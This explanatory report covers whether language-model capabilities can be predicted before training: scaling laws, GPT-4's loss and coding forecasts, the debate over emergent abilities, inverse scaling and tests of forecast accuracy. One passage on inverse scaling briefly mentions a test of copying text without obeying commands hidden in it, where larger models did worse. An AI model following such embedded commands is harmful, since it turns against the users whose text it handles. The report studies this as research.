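# Can an AI model's specific capabilities be predicted before it is trained?

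## What did OpenAI and Anthropic say could be predicted?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions on an enormous amount of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a usable assistant, using methods such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

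Pretraining a leading model costs too much for trial and error, so developers train small models first and extrapolate. They agree that this method can forecast how accurately the planned model will predict text, but they have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether it can also forecast what the model will be able to do. The AI company Anthropic argued in 2022 that specific abilities can appear without warning. In 2023, its rival OpenAI reported that it had forecast part of GPT-4's programming ability.

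Both arguments rest on two quantities, training compute and loss. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the loss at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The average over many tokens is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

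As compute grows, loss falls along a regular curve, and researchers call the formula fitted to it a scaling law. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that further training could still remove, so the absolute gains shrink. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) credits these laws with making progress predictable despite the diminishing returns. Developers still rely on them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and adds that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

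Predicting a model's loss is the most modest kind of forecast. A developer may also want to predict the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. This is harder because the score can depend on things that loss doesn't measure. For instance, the result on a multiple-choice question depends partly on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models* (2024) identifies this as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

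The most ambitious forecast would state every ability a model will have, including those nobody has written a test for. Extrapolation can't predict untested abilities because there are no scores to extrapolate from. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related distinction between predicting the specific abilities of a model with a given size and training data and predicting all the abilities that language models could ever develop.

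### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), extensive tuning was not feasible on a run as large as GPT-4's. The company instead built training methods that behaved the same way at every scale, and it used a forecast of the final loss to check that they did. The formula was

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and L is the final loss. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term aC^b, with b negative, is the part that shrinks as compute grows. If b were −0.1 (an invented value), ten thousand times the compute would divide that part by about 2.5.

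OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methodology, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured their loss on code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data so that a model could not do well by memorising it. It then fitted a, b and c to these results and used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI said the prediction was made "with high accuracy", but it published a plot and no figure for the error. It has continued to measure loss on its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives loss figures for 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that they were measured on a held-out sample of OpenAI's code.

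Few people outside the company could do much with a loss on private code. OpenAI's second forecast concerned HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems in the language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, over a suitable set of problems, pass rates followed an approximate power law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

E is the average over the problems, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. Because of the logarithm, the left-hand side behaves like a loss and falls towards zero as the model improves. Reversing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the pass rates, which drops sharply if the model almost never solves a few of the problems.

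In an invented example, the planned model's compute is 1, α is 0.3, k is 0.2 and the logarithms are natural. At a thousandth of that compute, C^(−k) is about 3.98, the right-hand side is 1.19, and the geometric mean pass rate is e^(−1.19), or about 30%. At full compute, the right-hand side is 0.3 and the pass rate is 74%. A developer who had tested only small models could fit α and k to their results and predict the 74% before training the planned model. At a millionth of the compute, the pass rate would be below 1%, and the developer would need a great many attempts to measure it.

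OpenAI's forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero, and very low rates are hard to estimate. The company therefore limited the forecast to problems that every model in the series would solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The GPT-4 Technical Report plots only the third-easiest group, which had 23 problems, and the forecast for that group was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This is surprising, because small models should provide the most data on easy problems.

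The choice of problems limits the result more than the missed prediction does. The forecast covers only problems that small models already solve occasionally, so OpenAI was extrapolating the growth of an ability that those models had to a slight degree. The formula gives no forecast for problems that small models always fail, which is where a wholly new ability would first appear. OpenAI also did not publish an advance forecast of the results that drew the most attention to GPT-4. The model solved 67.0% of HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor GPT-3.5, and scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam on which GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth.

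OpenAI made its loss forecast shortly after the training run began, not before, and registered its coding forecasts at some point before the run ended. OpenAI says it used no partial results from the run for either, so both still test whether small models can be used to predict a large one's performance. But it did not say where it had registered the coding forecasts, and readers learned of them only when it published the outcome. Both formulas also leave out post-training. That mattered little for GPT-4, which did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

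Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's forecasting because the company, citing competition and safety, withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware and the make-up of its data. The report's charts set GPT-4's compute to 1 instead of giving the actual figure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the GPT-4 entry in a university index of developers' openness, gives the company zero for disclosing the size of its training data and quotes the report's statement about withholding these details as the reason. The secrecy makes the forecasts harder to judge. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) points out that the equation, the training set-up and the optimisation method can each change the resulting scaling law. Someone who knows only that one curve fitted well cannot tell how many other reasonable curves would have given wrong predictions.

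An amateur forecast of GPT-4's performance, made from public information, gives some idea of how much inside knowledge helped. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* reports that the forecast for one benchmark was 79.4%, while the model scored 86.4%. The forecaster thought OpenAI's own predictions were probably more accurate, and that the biggest limitation of the amateur method was that it ignored algorithmic advances.

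In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI said it was only "starting to develop methodology" for predicting measures other than loss. It acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict, such as performance on a test where larger models had tended to do worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In the technical report, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" for future models, and it hoped other developers would adopt the same goal.

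It is unclear whether OpenAI did so. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, repeated the ambition, promising investment in forecasting and "data-driven predictions" in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. No later forecast has become as well known as those for GPT-4, although OpenAI may have made some without publishing them. In 2025 it released GPT-4.5, a larger model, as a research preview. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4.5 System Card* that it was "still exploring" the model's capabilities and looked forward to uses it had not expected.

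### Anthropic's account of predictability and surprise

A year before GPT-4, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described four features of such models: their general capability improves smoothly with scale, their specific capabilities can change abruptly with scale, their inputs are open-ended, and so are their outputs.

OpenAI relied on smooth general scaling, in which loss falls predictably as long as model size, data and compute grow in the right proportions. Ganguli and colleagues compare the three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because too little of one limits the gain from the others. Lower loss also tends to go with better results on many tasks, on average. A company can therefore estimate how much improvement its money will buy, which makes investing in a large model less risky. The AI researcher Sam Bowman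 wrote in 2023 that prediction this precise is unusual in the history of software, and that it helps research teams win approval for projects that cost many millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Abrupt specific scaling means that performance on one task can stay flat as models grow much larger and then rise sharply. The paper's best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80% of the time. Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, followed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write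 programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose very slightly over a hundredfold increase in model size, then went from 6% to 13% when the size roughly doubled.

These examples come from few models. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the addition curve is a straight line between two points, and nobody can tell from it whether the ability arrived all at once or steadily over a thirteenfold increase in size. The paper reports an anecdotal impression that such jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare, and it calls for research into whether any early sign precedes them. Researchers soon disagreed about whether the jumps are real or result from how the answers are scored.

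The average loss can fall smoothly even when performance on one task jumps, because each task makes up a tiny part of the average. Suppose, for example, that one token in 100,000 of a test text is the answer to an addition problem, and that a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 80% where a smaller one gave it 1%. The loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0.2, but the average loss over the whole text falls by less than 0.00005, which is too little to see on a plot. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

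The arithmetic shows only that jumps are possible; finding out how individual tasks behave requires measuring them. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how, even though the overall curve is smooth, performance on some tasks improves steadily as models grow, while on others it levels off or gets worse. They also argue that averaging the loss over tokens discards information that would help predict performance on individual tasks.

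The paper's other two features concern things that no benchmark covers. A language model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. In their own experiment, Ganguli and colleagues gave Anthropic's language models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a use they oppose. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system that American courts have used. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones; the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. Accuracy on this task rose with model size without a sudden jump, but it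 was surprising that models nobody had built for the task could do it at all.

Developers have had the same experience with their own products. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, recalled that the team had not expected it to speak Italian or write Python, and that they learned from a user's tweet that it could build websites in JavaScript. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes him as saying "You have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what it can do. Willison quotes Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2022 paper, as writing when GPT-4 came out that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea how far the model's capabilities extended. By then OpenAI had forecast the model's loss and part of its coding performance, but those forecasts did not show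 the full range of what it could do.

Outputs are also open-ended, so the answer to even a fixed question is hard to foresee. When the researchers asked an Anthropic assistant to say something offensive, it listed offensive things that other AI systems had done and got several details wrong. Some properties do follow a trend across many outputs. In the same study, the toxicity of generated text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it is, rose smoothly with model size, so a developer could have forecast the general level but not any particular remark.

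OpenAI and Anthropic emphasized different things, but both said that loss can be predicted and that some specific capabilities cannot. OpenAI's coding result contradicts only the strongest claim in Anthropic's paper, that specific capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". Elsewhere, Ganguli and colleagues write that abilities *sometimes* emerge unpredictably, and they allow that developers may target a capability that has its own scaling law. OpenAI found such a case in HumanEval, but it predicted only the average over a group of problems and warned that a larger model may do worse on any single problem.

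Neither company claimed it could predict everything a new model would be able to do, and both turned to testing the finished model to find out. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recommended red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour before release. OpenAI had more than 50 experts do this with GPT-4, in fields from cybersecurity to biological risk.

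## Do abilities really appear suddenly as models grow?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave a name to the abrupt jumps that Ganguli and colleagues had described. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a chart of performance against training compute, performance stays flat at the level of random guessing, then rises well above it. The researchers, most of them at Google, collected dozens of examples.

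One example was a test of short arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition and subtraction. GPT-3 scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP. Another example was Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, which took up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without that change.

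Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. For example, extending GPT-3's flat line on Word in Context would have predicted that larger models would also guess. The compute threshold for an ability isn't fixed either, since GPT-3 and LaMDA needed different amounts in the arithmetic example. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the threshold.

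### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score answers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. As models in a family grow, their loss per token falls smoothly.
2. The probability p that a model gets a given token right is e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly too.
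3. Under exact match, a model earns credit only if every token of its answer is right. If its errors are independent, the chance of this for an answer of L tokens is p^L.
4. For a long answer, p^L stays near zero while p improves a great deal, and then climbs steeply.
5. A small set of test questions cannot distinguish a very low score from zero, and developers train few large models, so the chart has a gap where the climb should be.

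The table works this through for an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of right tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises steadily, while most of the rise in the last column comes after p passes 0.7. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would score zero about nine times in ten, and a researcher would then conclude that it could not do the task at all.

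Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. A model earns full credit on a question if it assigns the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise, so a small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument in three ways, starting with GPT-3's two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got answers fully right more often than chance would predict. This is good evidence that the small models already had part of the skill, but the test covered only four model sizes, too few to show in detail how smooth the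 curve is.

Next they surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a hand-compiled list appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. That percentage partly reflects how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. For a more direct check, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, a continuous metric that measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

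Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in small networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergence. One network's ability to classify handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a series correctly. The experiment shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. The researchers wrote that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

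Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring by exact match could make gradual progress look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because it did not predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

### Sharp and unpredictable are different things

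Schaeffer and colleagues attribute two properties to emergent abilities, sharpness and unpredictability, but a curve can have one without the other. If a developer could predict p for a planned model from the results of smaller ones, it could raise p to the tenth power to estimate where the exact-match score would start to climb, however steep the curve. OpenAI used a similar idea to forecast GPT-4's coding performance, fitting its formula to the logarithm of the pass rate.

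Small errors in predicting p cause much larger errors in the predicted score. Suppose the developer predicts p = 0.90 and so expects a score of 35%. If p turns out to be 0.88, the score is 28%, and if p is 0.92, it is 43%. A relative error of about 2% in p thus leads to a relative error of 20% to 25% in the score, and the effect is larger for longer answers.

The developer would also need to know how the errors cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent. If a model with p = 0.9 made all its mistakes in one tenth of its answers, it would get 90% of its answers fully right, instead of the 35% expected if errors were independent.

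After the release of GPT-4, Jason Wei, the lead author of the emergence paper, wrote in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth curves after the fact, but did not forecast the score of a model they had not yet tested.

Wei also argued that for many tasks exact match measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and being close doesn't make 37 more useful. This is a good reason to care about sharp jumps in exact-match scores, because a model that gets 82% of answers right can do work that a model that gets 3% right can't. But it doesn't refute the mirage argument about where the jumps come from, because a skill can improve gradually and still become useful suddenly.

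### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Switching to a continuous metric does not remove every jump, so scoring cannot explain them all. Wei gave the example of a BIG-Bench task, transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, on which even the loss curve bends sharply at a certain scale.

In a larger study, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University looked for jumps as a function of loss instead of compute. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical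 word problems in the two languages, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous metrics. The probability given to the right option still began to rise only once the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they showed that it can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is less confident, since neither uses the question. Du and colleagues suspected that this had happened with LaMDA, and estimated that only the largest LaMDA model had beaten random guessing.

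These results refute the claim that a continuous metric always smooths out the jump. They don't refute the account of exact-match arithmetic, because Du and colleagues did not apply continuous metrics to the word problems. Performance also climbed gradually, rather than leaping, once the loss had fallen below the tipping point of 2.2. Someone who knows the tipping point and can forecast loss could work out how much compute a model needs to reach it. But researchers can locate the tipping point only after seeing a model pass it, and the figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to models trained on other text, because their losses are not directly comparable.

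Chance may explain some jumps. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Developers can rarely afford to train a large model twice, so most scaling charts show one run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on addition with 200 different seeds at each size, keeping the design, data and settings the same. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that mastered the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

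The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size. A chart with one run per size could still show a sudden jump if one run happened to fail and the next largest happened to succeed. With other random seeds, the same task produced a smooth curve. The split between successful and failed runs remained when the researchers used a continuous metric, scoring each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens.

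Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, on the exam benchmark MMLU. They reset the last layers of the 0.5-billion-parameter version to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions, and repeated this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near zero because they had not relearned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, which is chance on MMLU. All 80 runs of a version three times as large scored around chance or above.

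In these experiments, some differences between runs are abrupt under any reasonable metric, which contradicts the strong form of the mirage argument. But an ability may first appear in a single run at a scale well above the smallest at which a model can learn it, so the thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed may partly reflect luck. The experiments don't establish that luck caused the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM, because the models tested were small and resetting a few layers is a much smaller change than repeating all of pretraining. If the pattern holds for large models, a good forecast would have to give a probability of success as well as an expected score.

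### How small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

The mirage argument explains why scores look abrupt when the loss curve is smooth. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead suppose that learning itself is abrupt and explain why the loss looks smooth.

In their model, knowledge consists of indivisible units called quanta, such as a fact or a simple procedure, and a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others. Networks learn them in order, starting with the most often useful, and larger networks learn more of them. The model also assumes that the kth quantum in this order is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a power law in which α is a positive constant.

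Each quantum that a network lacks adds some loss whenever it is needed to predict the text. After the network has learned n quanta, the excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta it still lacks, which is approximately proportional to n^(−α). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the network's size, and the loss follows a power law like those that developers observe. Most quanta are needed so rarely that learning one doesn't produce a visible drop in the average loss.

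Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each one, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, at different points in training, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. The researchers attribute this to most tokens depending on many quanta. This would also explain why some benchmarks improve gradually and others jump. Performance on a task would jump if the task depended on one quantum, or on several that networks learn at about the same time. The explanation is hard to test, though, because a process with no discrete units could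 also produce gradual improvement. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything networks learn comes in discrete units, and they note that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

Later work has kept parts of the theory and questioned others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used it to derive a scaling law for training on limited text, in which model size and the amount of distinct data jointly limit the number of skills learned. A study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), provides more direct evidence of hidden jumps. It split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that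 the average had obscured.

### When larger models do worse

Some abilities get worse before they get better as models grow. A formula like p^10 can make steady improvement look sudden, but it doesn't explain the initial decline, because p^10 rises whenever p does.

Researchers ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find such cases. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. People find most of the winning tasks easy. One asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending, "fonder". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models can fail this way when a wrong answer is more probable as text than the right one. A model that predicts text better then does worse at the task.

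In Hindsight Neglect, another winner, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and happens to win. The bet was still bad, because on average it would lose $88. Before the question, the model sees several worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Looking only at the outcome gives the right answer in all of these examples but the wrong answer in the final question. Among the models in the contest, larger ones did worse on this task. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend, though Google's PaLM had done so first. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, most models were nearly perfect on the task.

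The PaLM results showed how unreliable such trends are. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested all 11 tasks on a version of PaLM trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still declined with size on four tasks, but on six, including Hindsight Neglect, it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. The paper suggested that each task contains an easier distractor task. In this explanation, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized ones do the distractor task, and large ones do the real task. For example, a medium-sized model might complete "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog" because it has learned that beagles are dogs but fails to account for the "not".

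The team did not test this explanation, and even when performance recovered, the largest PaLM model often did no better than the smallest. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on one logic task that most large models had failed, but did worse on the altered quotations than any version of GPT-3. Performance can also decline after improving. On a task that required models to copy out text without obeying commands hidden in it, performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP and then fell, apparently because the models had become better at following instructions. Such reversals are a worse problem for forecasters than steep curves, because the trend among small models can be the opposite of what happens in larger ones.

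Some benchmark scores may stay flat as models grow because opposing trends on easy and hard questions cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then recovered, while performance on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The overall score barely moved while the two trends roughly cancelled out, then climbed sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again. The researchers found similar patterns to varying degrees in five other benchmarks.

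Wu and Lo used a continuous metric based on the probability of the right option, and overall scores on MMLU and an arithmetic benchmark still rose sharply. On their account, a flat score can hide changes already under way in smaller models. However, they sorted questions by how badly the models below the jump had done on them, which can exaggerate a later recovery because the questions those models did worst on had the most room to improve.

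## How accurate have capability forecasts been?

Researchers usually test a forecasting method by setting aside the results of the largest models, predicting them from smaller ones and measuring the error. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of the research group Epoch AI did this with 11 model architectures whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, extrapolating to models with ten times the compute. His forecasts of the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, had an average error of 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points, still better than chance.

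Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found a similar contrast among 104 models that they trained themselves. They worked in two steps, predicting a planned model's loss from its compute and its ratio of training tokens to parameters, then converting the loss into an error rate with the formula

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

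where L is the loss, ε is roughly the error rate of random guessing, and k and γ are constants fitted to smaller models. This is a downstream scaling law, meaning one that predicts benchmark scores instead of loss. Using a twentieth of the compute of their largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, they predicted its average error rate over 17 tasks. They trained that model on three different text collections, and the forecasts were off by between 0.05% and 3% of the true value. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short description, the same method was off by 26% to 82%. If a model really gets 40% of questions wrong, a 3% error shifts the forecast by about one point and an 80% error shifts it by 32.

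Averages are easier to predict partly because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. But even a forecast of the average can depend on very few models. Gadre and colleagues fitted the second formula to six models, and leaving out the largest raised one prediction error from 0.05% to 10.6%.

Scores on multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag are particularly hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose that, as models grow, the probability of the right option rises from 2% to 4% while that of one wrong option rises from 1% to 5%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model did. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect in five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with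 Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of questions showed such a close correlation. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the link with compute further.

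Using the Brier score didn't restore the link between a model's scale and its performance. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probabilities that a model assigns to the wrong options. However, they measured the link one question at a time, and some of the noise should average out over a whole benchmark.

### The 2025 dispute over downstream scaling laws

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed each of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data separately. Only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth curve that a simple formula could fit. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, scattered widely or showed no trend.

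The trend could also depend on how the experiment was set up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but improved steadily in another group's experiments, which offered more answer choices. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, Lourie and colleagues found that one training dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

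Later that year, a team at Apple reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Here C is training compute, A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark, and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. The formula has the same form as the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding performance, but it uses the logarithm of the overall score, while OpenAI averaged the logarithms for individual problems.

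The team trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio matters because the same compute can train a small model on a lot of text or a large one on less, with different results. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Across 12 benchmarks the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on easy science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Predicting the probability of the right answer first, and then the score from that probability, roughly tripled the error because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. A version of the formula with separate terms for model size and data also worked for other ratios, with an average error of 1.8 points.

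The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The largest run in Gadre's data used about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, so the Apple team tested its forecasts at scales that Lourie and colleagues hardly observed. Gadre's 46 tasks also included many on which small models can only guess, while the Apple team chose 12 popular benchmarks and excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit. The Apple team also kept its training method fixed and had dozens of compute budgets to fit. Under those conditions, it predicted HellaSwag to within 3 points, while Gadre and colleagues' prediction for the same benchmark had been far off.

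Krajewski and colleagues write that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task, and only for a given mixture of training data. Models they trained on web text alone stayed at chance on code and mathematics. A developer whose small models already score clearly above chance can therefore expect to predict the score of a model trained with several times more compute to within a few points. Neither paper offers a way to predict performance on a task when every available model still scores at chance.

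Poorly tuned small models may explain some of the failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each model size. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. With only 4 or 16 combinations, they could not find a scaling law for loss. With 64 they found an imprecise one, and with 256 an accurate one, even though the models they fitted had only 4 to 34 million parameters. Small models need this search more than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. These results concern loss, and the researchers assume that models with equal loss on the same data have equal abilities. They also warn that extrapolation still compounds small errors.

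### Methods that need results from the model itself

The forecasts described so far use only smaller models, so a developer can make them before training begins. Other methods need the finished model, or at least the start of its training run.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families, without training any new models. They looked for a few underlying abilities that would account for the differences in scores. One general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation, and adding two more, which they interpret as reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within a family, these abilities rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, so forecasts that pool families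 and use only compute are poor.

To predict scores on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating the score to the three abilities. They fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and tested it on the 30 trained with more. On four tasks from the list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the forecasts were much more accurate than those based on compute. The method also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

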